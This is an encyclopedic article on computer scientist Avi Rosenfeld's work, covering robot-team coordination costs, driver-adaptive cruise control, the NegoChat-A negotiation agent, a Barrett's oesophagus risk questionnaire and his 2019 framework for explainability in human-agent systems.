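# Avi Rosenfeld: career and research in artificial intelligence

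## Career and doctoral research on robot teams

Avi Rosenfeld is an Israeli computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence and data science at the Jerusalem College of Technology (JCT), also called the Lev Academic Center. He earned his doctorate at Bar-Ilan University in 2007 with a thesis on how robots and programs can coordinate. He later studied systems that work with people and how such systems can explain their decisions. JCT has a Faculty of Engineering and Computer Science and research centres in fields such as electro-optics and medical imaging, according to its *Faculty Research Profile*, a survey of its staff's work from 2017 to 2021.

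In this work, an agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions towards a goal. In a multi-agent system, several agents act in the same environment and their actions affect one another. In a human-agent system, people and agents work on a task together. Many agents rely on a model trained on data, and a feature is one field of the model's input, such as a patient's age. A transparent model, such as a small decision tree, has a decision process that a person can follow directly, while following a black-box model's process requires another tool.

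### Career

Rosenfeld's first papers date from 2004, when he was a doctoral student at Bar-Ilan working with Gal Kaminka, who studies teams of robots, and Sarit Kraus, who studies multi-agent systems. In *Adaptive Robot Coordination using Interference Metrics*, Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus (2004) built on a measure they called interference, the total time that robots spend resolving conflicts over space. His thesis, *A Study of Dynamic Coordination Mechanisms* (Rosenfeld, 2007), followed in February 2007 and lists Kaminka and Kraus as supervisors. Bar-Ilan's catalogue entry for the thesis gives 13 June 2007 as the date of the degree.

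By then Rosenfeld was moving to JCT. The main robot study of his thesis came out in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, online in October 2007 and in print the next year. *A study of mechanisms for improving robotic group performance* (Rosenfeld, Kaminka and colleagues, 2008) lists the college's Department of Industrial Engineering as his first address and Bar-Ilan as his second. JCT's 2017–2021 profile lists him as a professor. Kaminka's *Full Curriculum Vitae*, which has entries up to 2024, lists Rosenfeld as a doctoral student advised jointly with Kraus and as a member of the college's faculty.

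Kaminka and Kraus were Rosenfeld's constant co-authors in the early years. Onn Shehory of IBM Research joined them for the 2008 paper, and Claudia Goldman for work on searching computer networks. Kraus remained a collaborator long afterwards. JCT's list of Rosenfeld's publications from 2017 to 2019 includes a paper with Kraus, Samuel Barrett and Peter Stone on agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, one with Sebastian Stein, Enrico Gerding and Nicholas Jennings on charging electric cars, and medical studies with groups of physicians. Rosenfeld wrote the 2019 paper on explainability with Ariella Richardson, a JCT colleague. According to Kaminka, she completed her doctorate in 2011 under the same two supervisors. The bibliography site CSAuthors, in its entry *Avi Rosenfeld*, lists at least 63 papers between 2004 and 2024.

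Avi Rosenfeld and Ariel Rosenfeld are different people. According to Bar-Ilan University's *Dr. Ariel Rosenfeld* page, Ariel completed a doctorate there under Kraus in 2017 and also studies human-agent interaction.

### Why more robots can do less work

Rosenfeld's doctoral research began with the puzzle that robot teams do not always show the diminishing returns economists expect when a firm adds workers to a fixed workshop. Under diminishing returns, each new worker adds less output than the one before, but still adds some. One earlier experiment had found this pattern in robot teams, though with no more than five robots. Two other groups had reported that total output fell beyond a certain team size.

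Rosenfeld and colleagues explain the fall through density. They consider a circle around a spot that every robot must reach, such as the home base where the team drops what it has found. The density is the floor area that robots cover inside the circle, divided by the area of the circle. Three robots that each cover 0.20 square metres, in a circle with a radius of 1.5 metres, give a density of (3 × 0.20) / 7.1, or about 0.08. Output is zero at a density of 1, because the robots block one another completely, and at a density that stays at 0, because no robot is reaching the base. The best value lies in between, and every rule for avoiding collisions shifts it. A robot that backs off five metres after a near miss leaves more room than one that backs off one metre. The longer retreat wastes time in a small team but may keep a large one productive.

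To see how much the rule matters, they compared seven ways of handling collisions in simulated foraging, a standard test in which robots search an area for objects and carry them to the base. The simulator, Teambots, modelled a field of about 10 by 10 metres with 40 pucks, half stationary and half moving at random. Each trial lasted nine simulated minutes.

| Method | What each robot does |
|---|---|
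| Noise | Steers away from a likely collision, with some randomness in its direction so that it does not get trapped |
| Aggression | Near a teammate, picks at random in every cycle between pushing ahead and backing away for 10 seconds |
| Repel | Moves directly away from the nearest robot for 50 seconds |
| TimeRand | Takes no precautions; after 10 seconds with almost no movement, wanders at random for 15 seconds |
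| TimeRepel | Takes no precautions; after 15 seconds without movement, reverses for 5 seconds |
| Gothru | Passes straight through robots and obstacles, which is possible only in simulation |
| Stuck | Has no means of avoiding or resolving a collision |

Team sizes ranged from 1 to 30, and 100 trials for each combination made 21,000 in total. Only Gothru, the imaginary robot that never has to give way, showed the economists' curve over the whole range. Performance under every other method peaked, and often dropped steeply afterward. Aggression peaked at 30.84 pucks with 13 robots. The choice of method mattered about as much as the number of robots. In teams of 10, Aggression averaged over 30 pucks, Noise about 20 and Stuck fewer than 8.

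Aggression did best in teams of 10 and Repel in teams of 30, yet the density near the base was almost the same in both cases, about 0.18 within half a metre and 0.15 within one metre. This is consistent with a given task having a single best density. Calculating that density in advance would be difficult because the model would need the speed, position and heading of every robot. Rosenfeld and his co-authors instead looked for a quantity that a robot could track for itself.

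### The combined coordination cost

Their answer was the combined coordination cost, or CCC. It adds up the resources that a robot spends on avoiding conflicts with teammates and on dealing with the consequences. For one robot,

C = P₁C₁ + P₂C₂ + … + PₜCₜ

where each C on the right is the amount of one resource, such as time or fuel, and each P is the weight of that resource. The weights sum to 1. If time has a weight of 0.7 and fuel 0.3, a robot that loses 100 units of time and 40 units of fuel to its teammates has a CCC of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40, or 82. To make the two comparable, Rosenfeld and colleagues treated time as a steady drain on fuel, at a rate that made it about 70 percent of the total cost.

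CCC counts effort before, during and after a collision, so it includes time a robot spends keeping out of others' way even if it never collides. An earlier measure by Dani Goldberg and Maja Matarić counted only the time in which robots collided, and they found that output rose with interference. Rosenfeld's group found the reverse with CCC and suggested that the different definitions may explain why.

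Across teams of 1 to 30 foraging robots, the average correlation between CCC and output was −0.94 when time was the scarce resource, −0.95 when fuel was, and −0.94 for the weighted mixture. A correlation of −1 would mean that output falls in a perfectly straight line as cost rises. Correlations were similarly strong in a second task, in which up to 23 robots started in a room of about 3 by 3 metres with one exit barely wider than a robot, and the search ended when one of them found a target outside. The correlation between coordination cost and the time or fuel used in the search was between 0.97 and 0.99. It is positive because using more time or fuel is a worse result.

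These figures are high partly because of the set-up. As the authors point out, time spent on evasion in a nine-minute trial reduces the time left for carrying pucks. Gothru also has a cost of zero by definition. The correlation shows that the measure captures most of what separates a good method from a bad one, but it is weaker evidence that conflicts over space cause the losses.

The researchers also removed the home base and let robots deposit each puck where they found it, with everything else unchanged. Every method then improved as robots were added, across the whole range of team sizes, and the differences between most methods shrank. A larger room with a wider exit had the same effect on the search task. The ranking of the methods also depended on which resource was scarce. In the foraging trials with limited fuel, TimeRand and TimeRepel did best in medium-sized teams, though neither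 had ever ranked first when time was limited. Because no single method suits all purposes, the second half of the paper has the robots choose methods for themselves.

### Robots that adjust their own coordination

A robot's total costs aren't known until its task ends, so while working it keeps a running estimate, V, of how likely a conflict is. V starts at a set value, rises by a fixed step in every cycle in which the robot senses a likely collision, and falls by a fixed step in every other cycle. The robots exchange no messages, so teammates can hold quite different values of V at the same moment. V is a proxy for CCC that tracks the events that cause the cost rather than adding up the cost itself.

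Rosenfeld and colleagues used V in two ways. The simpler was to adjust a single method. In an adaptive version of Repel, V sets how long the robot retreats, so a robot in a crowd backs off for longer than one in the open. The other was to switch between methods. The robot uses Noise, which requires the fewest resources, when V is below 100, Aggression when V is between 100 and 200, and Repel when V is above 200. If Noise does not clear a blockage, V keeps rising until the robot moves to the next method, and V falls again once the way is free.

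The starting value, steps and thresholds still need to be set, and two procedures can do this. Hill climbing changes them at random and keeps a change if the team's output improves. Gradient learning varies each value separately, then moves all of them in the direction that improved output. Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards over many attempts, would have needed thousands of trials, too many for real robots. A robot that broke down during the job could also make the learned policy obsolete.

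The best fixed retreat time for Repel increased with team size: 5 seconds for up to 10 robots, 10 seconds for 10 to 15, 20 seconds for 15 to 20, and 50 seconds for 20 to 30. The adaptive version often matched the best fixed version at each size, although the robots had no information about team size. Averaged over all sizes, it beat each fixed version by a statistically significant margin. Starting from the 20-second retreat, gradient learning raised average output by about 5 percent after its first iteration and by 10 percent by the third.

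Switching between methods did even better in foraging, often beating the fixed methods it drew on by more than 20 percent. This is surprising, because one would expect a team that picks among three methods only to equal the best of them. Rosenfeld and his co-authors attribute the gains to changes in crowding from minute to minute within a trial, which mean that no single method is right throughout. In one trial with 25 robots, a size at which Repel was the best fixed choice, the team spent 56 percent of its time in Noise, 11 percent in Aggression and only 33 percent in Repel.

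A variant in which the whole team switched methods whenever one robot did supports this reading. It did slightly better than independent switching in small and medium teams but clearly worse in large ones, where a single robot with a free path could make the whole team switch back to Noise. The gains were smaller in the search task. Adaptive TimeRand cut search times by nearly 10 percent compared with the best fixed version, and switching between Noise and TimeRand gave a modest but significant improvement.

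All of these results come from simulation. Other researchers had moved Teambots code onto physical Nomad N150 robots, but this study did not test real robots, whose sensors and wheels fail in ways that a simulator may not reproduce. The simulated robots were also identical. A team of fast and slow robots would need a way to put their costs on one scale, which Rosenfeld and his coauthors left for later work. The heuristics are also not guaranteed to find the best policy. Earlier theoretical work had shown that computing the best joint policy is intractable in general for robots that see only part of their surroundings and do not communicate, so the paper compares the heuristics with fixed methods rather than with an optimum. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Robot Coordination Based on Resource Spending Velocity* (Erusalimchik, 2009), a master's thesis that Kaminka supervised, addresses the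 missing theory of why such adaptive methods work.

### From robots to schedules and search

The thesis has a wider aim than the 2008 paper. Rosenfeld treats coordination as a problem of algorithm selection, in which an agent needs an easily obtained local measurement to choose among several methods. The first extension added communication overhead to CCC. In small foraging teams, robots that sent no messages did best. Medium-sized teams did better when robots close to a collision exchanged information, and large teams did better when a central server tracked every robot. Rosenfeld then gave each robot an adjustable radius within which it contacted teammates, ranging from zero to the whole field. In medium and large teams, this matched or beat all three fixed schemes. In 2019 he published a paper of his own on adaptive communication, which JCT lists among his publications.

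Rosenfeld also compared algorithms for constraint problems, in which each agent controls one choice, the choices restrict one another, and the group tries to break as few restrictions as possible. In graph colouring, for example, each agent picks one of three colours for its point in a network and tries to differ from its neighbours. The algorithms included OptAPO, which passes information to a mediator that solves part of the problem centrally, and DBO, in which agents communicate only with their neighbours. With 100 rounds of computation, OptAPO did best on average. With only 10 rounds, it fell well behind on the larger networks, and a penalty for long-distance messages also favoured DBO. Over 100 random problems, choosing between the two based on the time limit and the message penalty worked better than using either one alone and came close to the best possible selection.

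For scheduling, he devised a measure called tightness, which is the longest time a task might take divided by the time window available for it. An agent can calculate this without communicating with others. At a tightness of 1 or less, the task always fits, so the agent loses nothing by deciding alone. Between 1 and 1.5, sending all the details to a central scheduler worked better. From about 1.75, the scheduler could no longer handle the full problem in the 10 seconds it had, and local decisions were again better. One sentence of the thesis states this policy with the two options reversed, but the results and the worked example support the version given here. Rosenfeld acknowledges that the upper threshold is specific to that scheduler, and a faster one would change it.

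On 100 new scheduling problems with no penalty for communication, the policy did no better than an alternative that simply tried the central approach for two seconds before deciding. When each message carried a small penalty, the policy beat all the alternatives and fell short of the best possible selection by a statistically insignificant margin. This result relied on the assumption that each agent contributes roughly equally to the outcome, which Rosenfeld concedes may not hold for more varied problems.

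The last extension concerned peer-to-peer networks, in which documents sit on many small devices and there is no central search engine. An index that records which devices hold each word finds rare words well, but its entries for common words grow enormous. Asking one device after another finds common words quickly but may never find a rare one. Rosenfeld, Goldman and colleagues (2007), in *An Agent Architecture for Hybrid P2P Free-Text Search*, combined the two methods in a system called PHIRST. It caps the number of index entries per word, uses the words' frequency to estimate how much work each kind of search would take, and chooses the one that takes less. If half of all documents contain a word and the user wants 20 results, asking devices one by one should take about 40 visits. This was the joint paper that won the best paper award at the Cooperative Information Agents workshop in 2007.

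In the thesis, Rosenfeld tested PHIRST on 2,000 web pages about films, using 1,000 popular search phrases from the Internet Movie Database and a cap of 75 entries per word. When users wanted five results per query, PHIRST found 99.9 percent of what a full index would have returned, with about a fifth of the search effort. It found 97.8 percent when they wanted 20 results, but only 33 percent when they wanted every match, because the cap had discarded most of the entries for common words.

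## Applied work with drivers, negotiators and doctors

After his doctorate, Rosenfeld moved from agents that coordinate with one another to agents that deal with people. Unlike a robot's teammates, which run programs its designers can read, people behave inconsistently and often can't describe their own preferences. With Kraus, he combined machine learning with theories of human behaviour from psychology and economics. In *Toward Adapting Cars to Their Drivers*, Rosenfeld, Bareket and colleagues (2012) explain that with ample data on people's behaviour, a model can learn to predict it as well as the best theory does. They add that in complex situations with too little data, features borrowed from a theory make the model more accurate than either the data or the theory alone.

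### Cruise control that adapts to the driver

Their article is about adaptive cruise control, which uses radar to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead. In the cars they studied, the driver chose a gap setting from 1 to 6, and the system started at 6. They aimed to predict which setting a particular driver would choose in particular conditions, so that the car could start with it.

The data came from an earlier field test in which 96 people each drove a specially equipped car for four weeks on their ordinary trips. During the first week the cruise control only held a constant speed, and the adaptive version was available for the other three weeks. Zevi Bareket and David LeBlanc, of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, co-wrote the field test's official report. Claudia Goldman and Omer Tsimhoni worked for General Motors.

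The feature for driving style came from a 1996 study of 36 drivers by Fancher and Bareket. It sorts people into three types by how they drive without cruise control. Hunters stay less than about 1.2 seconds behind the car ahead and tend to go at least 1 mile per hour faster than the surrounding traffic. Gliders stay more than 2.2 seconds behind and tend to go at least 1 mile per hour slower. Followers fall in between. The researchers assigned each driver a type based on the driver's first week.

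They then trained two kinds of model. A decision tree, which predicts by working through a series of questions, picked one of the six settings. A regression model predicted a number such as 3.5, which the car would round to a setting, so small errors counted for less than large ones.

| Features the model received | Accuracy of the decision tree | Correlation for the regression model |
|---|---|---|
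| Driving conditions, demographics and driving style | 68.9% | 0.78 |
| Driving conditions and demographics | 66.1% | 0.75 |
| Driving style, without demographics | 46% | 0.55 |
| Driving conditions only | 36.5% | 0.40 |
| None (always the most common or average setting) | 27.3% | −0.03 |

The driver's age, sex, income and education improved the model's accuracy by almost 30 percentage points, and adding driving style improved it by less than 3 more. According to the researchers, the second gain was small because demographics already reveal most of a driver's style. A second decision tree predicted driving style from demographics with 95 percent accuracy.

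Both results may overstate how well the method would work for a new driver. Three age groups, two sexes, three income levels and three education levels make 54 combinations, so the 96 drivers averaged fewer than two per combination. A large tree could use the combination almost as an identity number, linking a driver to the settings he or she chose on other trips. Testing the method on drivers left out of the training data would rule this out, but neither 2012 paper on the project describes such a test. The papers also differ on who the hunters are. *Learning Driver's Behavior to Improve the Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control*, the conference paper, says they tend to be young men with more than a high school education, while the longer article says they are young men and women with only a high school education.

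The full decision tree had 1,313 leaves and branches, and the driving experts on the project thought it fitted the data too closely. They preferred a tree with four levels and 50 leaves and branches, even though its accuracy was only 62 percent. This tree was small and transparent enough for the experts to judge whether its rules made sense.

The team also tried to predict when drivers would turn the system on or off. People driving manually kept doing so in 91 percent of cases, so a model that always predicted no change would be 91 percent accurate but miss every time someone turned the system on. A standard decision tree with all the features found 35 percent of those moments, compared with 7 percent without demographics or style. Penalizing missed cases more heavily raised the share to 63 percent but lowered overall accuracy from 93 to 88 percent. Personal features hardly helped predict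 when drivers would turn the system off, as the standard tree found 37 percent of cases with them and 35 percent without. To the researchers' surprise, those decisions depended more on how quickly the system slowed the car. Gentler braking might therefore do more than personalization to keep people using the system.

Rosenfeld is the first author of both 2012 papers and the first and corresponding author of a 2015 journal article, *Learning drivers behavior to improve adaptive cruise control*. Kraus co-wrote the 2012 papers but not the 2015 article. Because the 2012 analysis used recorded trips, it could not show whether drivers would welcome a car that chose the gap for them. Goldman, Harounian and colleagues (2020) addressed that question more directly in *Adaptive Driving Agent*, a study without Rosenfeld that tested 94 people in simulated driving. Their agent learned to adjust the automated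 driving style, and people intervened less often. Shift Magazine's *Going My Way* (2020) described a Hyundai cruise control system that mimics its driver.

In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016) presented PLASTIC, a method for agents that join unfamiliar teammates. The agent compares its new teammates' behaviour with that of past teammates and reuses what it learned with the most similar ones. They tested it with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit task, in which agents work together to trap a moving target, and with seven in simulated robot soccer. Although independent developers had written the teammates without designing them to be alike, the agent found enough similarity to adapt quickly. Samuel Barrett led the work, which drew on four earlier conference papers.

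### A negotiator that chats

In the early 2010s, most programs that negotiated with people required them to choose their offers from menus. In *NegoChat-A*, Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues (2016) built an agent that negotiates in typed English. Adding a language component to an existing agent had not worked. KBAgent, which they regarded as the best agent for negotiating with people, made one offer every two minutes, each covering all the issues. People found it hard to negotiate only in complete packages, so the researchers changed the strategy as well as the interface.

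The new strategy draws on bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited information and effort and settle for what is good enough. In one version, aspiration adaptation theory, people rank their goals by urgency, look for a good enough value for each, and lower a target if they cannot meet them all. People looking for a house, for example, might treat price, size and location this way; they do not usually combine them into a single score. Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, had looked for this pattern in the strategies people described for simple optimization problems, in programs that others wrote to solve them, and in two negotiation problems. They concluded that agents meant to simulate or deal with people should use key elements of the theory. NegoChat-A also uses anchoring, the tendency of an opening proposal to affect where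 a negotiation ends.

In the test case, an employer and a job candidate had 30 minutes to agree on salary, job description, pension, working hours, a company car and promotion, which allowed 1,296 possible agreements. Both sides' scores fell as time passed, and either could walk out but would be penalized for it. Neither knew which of three scoring schemes the other had. To learn which issues people raise first, the researchers had 16 pairs of people negotiate. Israelis typically started with salary and then turned to the job description, as did Americans in a similar pilot. Egyptians started with the job description.

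NegoChat-A builds on KBAgent's way of ranking offers, which gives each offer o the value

QOValue(o) = min{rank_a × lu_a, (lu_a + lu_b) × rank_b}

where a is the agent and b the other party. Rank is how highly the offer stands on that party's own scores, from 0 to 1, and lu is a measure of how likely that party is to accept it. Taking the smaller of the two numbers keeps the agent from favouring an offer that suits only one side. KBAgent starts with the highest value and makes concessions as the rounds pass. NegoChat-A then works as follows:

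1. It takes KBAgent's offer for the current round as a reference point. It collects every agreement that is at least as good for itself and no more than 200 points worse for the person.
2. It opens with the complete package in this set that gives it the highest score. This is the anchor.
3. If the person objects to some items, it treats the rest as settled. Among the open issues, it turns to the one that people usually raise first and proposes the value that is best for itself.
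4. If the person rejects that value, it discards the agreements that combine it with the terms already settled and tries another. If none are left, it reopens the last issue settled.
5. After 25 seconds of silence, it makes a new complete offer.

Rosenfeld and his co-authors chose the 200-point margin arbitrarily. They included it because people may accept a package that is worse for them on paper if it gives them the salary they want.

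A classifier sorted each of the person's sentences into one or more of 58 categories, such as accepting the salary or offering a nine-hour day. To reply, the program randomly picked a sentence that a person had written for the same purpose, including any spelling mistakes. The classifier interpreted only 54 percent of people's sentences exactly right in games with NegoChat-A, and 58 percent in games with KBAgent, where people wrote less. Large language models have since made this approach to language obsolete.

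In the main experiment, Israeli participants, mostly students, played against one of the two agents without knowing that it was a program. The paper gives their number as 126, although the group sizes add up to 123. These are the average results, including negotiations that ended without agreement:

| Agent | Agent's role | Agent's score | Person's score | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBAgent | Candidate | 410 | 362 | 1,001 |
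| NegoChat-A | Candidate | 464 | 333 | 623 |
| KBAgent | Employer | 356 | 314 | 1,243 |
| NegoChat-A | Employer | 407 | 332 | 953 |

NegoChat-A scored significantly higher than KBAgent in both roles and finished sooner, but part of its gain came at the expense of the people it negotiated with. Among people who played the employer and reached an agreement, those facing NegoChat-A averaged 342 points and those facing KBAgent averaged 378, a significant difference. People who played the candidate did slightly better overall against NegoChat-A, but only because fewer of their negotiations failed (3 of 33, compared with 5 of 30 against KBAgent). Those who reached an agreement averaged 344 points against NegoChat-A and 369 against KBAgent. When failed negotiations were excluded, NegoChat-A's advantage over KBAgent in the employer role was no longer significant. Rosenfeld and colleagues designed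 NegoChat-A to maximize its own score, and they suggest that an agent meant to help both sides would need a different strategy.

The experiment does not isolate what made the difference. NegoChat-A bargained issue by issue, opened with an anchor, and could make several offers in the time KBAgent took to make one. Language errors probably do not explain KBAgent's weaker results, because its score did not change significantly when an expert corrected its interpretation of people's messages in a separate trial. There is little evidence that anchoring helped. An earlier version without it, which Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues had presented in *NegoChat*, averaged 452 points as candidate, compared with 470 for NegoChat-A, and the difference was not significant. The pace of offers may not suit everyone, since Egyptian participants in a pilot found one every 25 seconds too frequent.

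### A questionnaire for Barrett's oesophagus

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower gullet, usually after years of acid reflux. It raises the risk of oesophageal cancer 30 to 60 times, according to ecancer's *Tick box questionnaire could significantly improve esophageal cancer survival rates*. Doctors diagnose it by endoscopy, passing a camera down the throat, but few people who have one turn out to have the condition. Rosenfeld, Graham and colleagues built a model called MARK-BE that uses a short questionnaire to identify who should have an endoscopy (*Development and validation of a risk prediction model to diagnose Barrett's oesophagus*, 2020).

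They used two case-control studies, which compare people who have a condition with people who don't. The first, BEST2, supplied 1,299 patients, of whom 880 had Barrett's oesophagus (40 of them with invasive cancer) and 419 were controls. A computer split them at random into 776 for training the model and 523 for testing it. The second, BOOST, supplied 198 patients with Barrett's oesophagus and 200 controls for an external check.

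BEST2 offered 40 features, and the team used two methods of feature selection to find a small set that could still predict well. The first was information gain, the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis:

gain = H(diagnosis) − H(diagnosis | answer)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the diagnosis is certain. Only 19 features showed any gain. The second method, correlation-based feature selection, removes features that mostly duplicate others. In its standard form, it rates a set of k features by

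merit = k·r_d / √(k + k(k − 1)·r_f)

where r_d is the features' average correlation with the diagnosis and r_f is their average correlation with one another. Two features that each have a correlation of 0.5 with the diagnosis score 0.71 together if they are unrelated. If they are duplicates, they score 0.5, the same as one alone.

Eight features remained: age, sex, smoking, waist circumference, duration of heartburn, duration of acidic taste, use of antireflux medicine, and frequency of stomach pain. More frequent stomach pain was associated with a lower risk. The best of several models was logistic regression, which adds up weighted answers and converts the total into a probability.

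The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random control. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 in training, 0.86 in testing and 0.81 in the BOOST group. With the cut-off set to catch 90 percent of patients with the condition, the model correctly cleared 68 percent of controls in training, 65 percent in testing and 58 percent in BOOST. *Screening for Barrett's Oesophagus*, a review, gives AUCs of 0.61 to 0.75 for other models, although figures from different groups of patients are not directly comparable.

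Rosenfeld is the first author, listed at both JCT and a gastroenterology research group at University College London. Laurence Lovat, of the same London group, is the last author before the members of the BEST2 study group. ecancer reports that Lovat led the work, while The Hospitalist names Rosenfeld. Choosing features and comparing models is close to Rosenfeld's other research, but the published abstract does not list who did each task.

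A case-control study cannot show how useful a test would be for screening, because the researchers decide how many participants have the condition. In BOOST, half of them did. *Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Barrett's Esophagus and Early Esophageal Adenocarcinoma* cites a review of more than 300,000 endoscopies that found far lower rates elsewhere. The last column of this table applies the accuracy from BOOST (90 percent of people with the condition and 58 percent of those without it were correctly identified) to those rates.

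| Group | Share with Barrett's oesophagus | Share of people flagged who have it |
|---|---|---|
| BOOST study | 50% | 68% |
| Reflux and other risk factors | 12% | 23% |
| Reflux symptoms | 3% | 6% |
| General population | 0.8% | 2% |

Among 1,000 people with reflux symptoms, the questionnaire would flag about 434, of whom 27 would have the condition, and it would miss 3 others who have it. More than half of the group would be spared an endoscopy. In the general population, about 1 in 60 people flagged would have the condition.

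Even these estimates hold only if the questions work equally well outside the two studies. Patients who already know they have Barrett's oesophagus often take antireflux medicine because of the diagnosis, so asking about the medicine may be better at separating known patients from controls than at finding undiagnosed patients. Pain may have appeared to lower the risk because some controls came to hospital with stomach pain. The model's probabilities would also need adjusting, since two thirds of the people in BEST2 had the condition. Rosenfeld and colleagues called for further calibration and validation in a prospective study in primary care, where doctors would give patients the questionnaire before anyone knew the diagnosis.

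MARK-BE has not become standard practice. *A Practical Guide to Incorporating Novel Barrett's Screening/Surveillance Tools into Clinical Practice* includes it among risk tools that gastroenterology societies do not recommend, although American guidelines allow doctors to consider such tools. One obstacle is that someone has to enter the answers by hand. Independent validation is uncommon in this field, and only two of six other tools described in *Screening for Barrett's esophagus and esophageal adenocarcinoma* had it.

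Rosenfeld and Lovat later applied the same approach to cancer itself. In *Development and validation of a multivariable risk factor questionnaire*, Ho, Rosenfeld and colleagues studied patients doctors had urgently referred for suspected cancer. They started with 251 features, dropped 101 that were missing for more than a fifth of patients, and selected 17 of the rest. The model's AUC was 0.71 in the testing group and 0.92 in the validation group. The confidence intervals do not overlap, which suggests that its accuracy depends heavily on which patients it is used for.

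## The 2019 account of explainability written with Ariella Richardson

The driving experts on the cruise control project had wanted a model whose rules they could judge. By the late 2010s, researchers in explainable AI (XAI), which aims to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, had held several workshops but had not agreed on a vocabulary. Rosenfeld and Ariella Richardson, of JCT's Department of Industrial Engineering, set out to provide one.

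Richardson earned her three degrees at Bar-Ilan and became a lecturer at JCT in 2011, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2021). Her thesis, *Mining and Classification of Multivariate Sequential Data* (Richardson, 2011), dealt with sequences in which each item has several attributes. One of its programs distinguished poor from proficient handwriting in children writing on a digital tablet. Most of her later research concerns health, including Parkinson's disease and stroke. She and Rosenfeld had already worked with Amos Azaria and Avshalom Elmalech on *Automated Agents' Behavior in the Trust-Revenge Game in Comparison to Other Cultures*, a study of how programs behave in a game of trust.

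Rosenfeld and Richardson first presented their work on explainability in a six-page workshop paper in 2018, with Richardson as first author. The full account, *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019), appeared as a preprint in April 2019 and in the November issue of the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. A three-page conference summary, *Why, Who, What, When and How about Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2020), kept the definitions but left out the scoring formula described below.

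### Defining the terms

Rosenfeld and Richardson review three older theories of explanation. Roger Schank thought that an explanation deals with an anomaly, something that does not fit a person's understanding of the world. Bas van Fraassen thought that it answers a question about why one possibility occurred rather than another. Peter Achinstein treated it as communication, in which one person gives another the knowledge they asked for. Achinstein's theory is the most general, and it allows for incomplete explanations. For example, if a neural network rates two pictures as similar and nobody can follow how it arrived at the score, showing someone the pictures may be enough of an explanation.

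Rosenfeld and Richardson also define explainability in terms of the receiver, as the human user's ability to understand the agent's logic. The symbols below lead up to this definition, with a model that predicts heart attacks as the example.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| F | The features | Age, weight and blood pressure |
| R | The records, each with a value for every feature | One row per patient |
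| T | The target, the label to be predicted | High or low risk |
| L | The learning algorithm, fitted to the records | The risk model |
| I | The interpretation, a function that returns a representation of L's logic | A set of rules on a screen |
| E | The explanation, the user's understanding of L by way of I | What the doctor now understands |

They combine these as

E = I(L(R × F, T))

which works from the inside out. R × F is the table of training data. L learns to match it to the labels in T, I represents what L has learned, and E is the understanding that results. An interpretation that covers every record and outcome is global. One that covers a single patient and that patient's result is local.

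The formula has no symbol for the user. Rosenfeld and Richardson expect two people to reach different values of E from the same I, but the right-hand side is the same for a cardiologist and a patient. The formula works as shorthand for the order of the steps, but nobody could use it to calculate E.

The quality of an interpretation depends on its explicitness, which is how readily the intended user understands it, and its faithfulness, which is how closely its logic matches the logic of L. If the heart model is a small decision tree that asks about age and then about blood pressure, a doctor can read the tree directly. The interpretation is then both explicit and faithful, a combination Rosenfeld and Richardson call transparency. If the model is instead a neural network, an engineer could train a small tree to imitate its answers. That tree would be just as easy to read but would match the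 network only roughly. A printout of the network's thousands of weights would be faithful, but almost no doctor could understand it.

Justification means giving reasons to accept a decision without describing how the model reached it. A doctor who tells a patient that the model has usually been right before is justifying the decision, and could do so with any model. Fairness is the absence of bias over a field such as sex or ethnicity, and is a property of L, not of the interpretation.

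In *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) argue that Rosenfeld and Richardson's "explainability" is really understandability, and that their "interpretability" is really explainability. They call a system transparent when it discloses information and explainable when it clarifies that information. For example, a rescue robot discloses its plan when it proposes searching the kitchen, and explains the plan when it adds that its sensors show two people trapped there.

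Much of this dispute is about words, but the choice of definition affects what a test has to measure. Verhagen and colleagues call the robot explainable once it gives its reasons, which an engineer can check without recruiting participants. Under Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition, testing whether the robot is explainable requires a study of its users.

Other writers have adopted the distinctions without disputing them. The review *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (2020) credits the pair with a notation for defining explainability in relation to neighbouring terms, and *Explaining Explaining* cites them on the differences between those terms. The journal version, *Explainability in human–agent systems*, had 194 citations in Scopus by April 2026.

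### Why, for whom and when

Rosenfeld and Richardson organize the rest of the subject around five questions: why a system should be explainable, to whom, what it should show, when, and how to evaluate the result. They consider the first question the most important and accept that a system may not need an explanation at all.

Rosenfeld and Richardson argue that explanations are unnecessary when a person controls a robot completely, since the robot is then an extension of its operator. Explanations may also be unnecessary when an agent has full control, if the reason for its choice is obvious or mistakes have no serious consequences. An agent's full control alone is a weak guide to whether explanations are needed, since they list self-driving cars among the systems that may have to explain their decisions before people will adopt them.

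Explanation is critical when the agent supports a person's task. A tutoring program has to explain its hints, and a doctor or rescue worker who makes the final decision needs grounds for accepting or rejecting the agent's advice. Rosenfeld and Richardson also mention NegoChat-A here, as an agent that argues for its position. Between the two extremes, explanation is beneficial, but the system could perform just as well without it. For instance, a hospital might trust a black-box model because of its excellent record, while researchers study its logic for clues about the disease.

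Trust can fall into either of the last two categories. Rosenfeld and Richardson borrow a distinction from research on workplaces, where knowledge-based trust depends on predicting what a colleague will do and identification-based trust requires understanding what the colleague wants. They suggest that any reasonable interpretation can support the first kind, but that the second requires a transparent model because only such a model shows the user the agent's actual logic. A user who suspects a mistake may also need transparency before trusting the agent again. These conjectures are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them experimentally.

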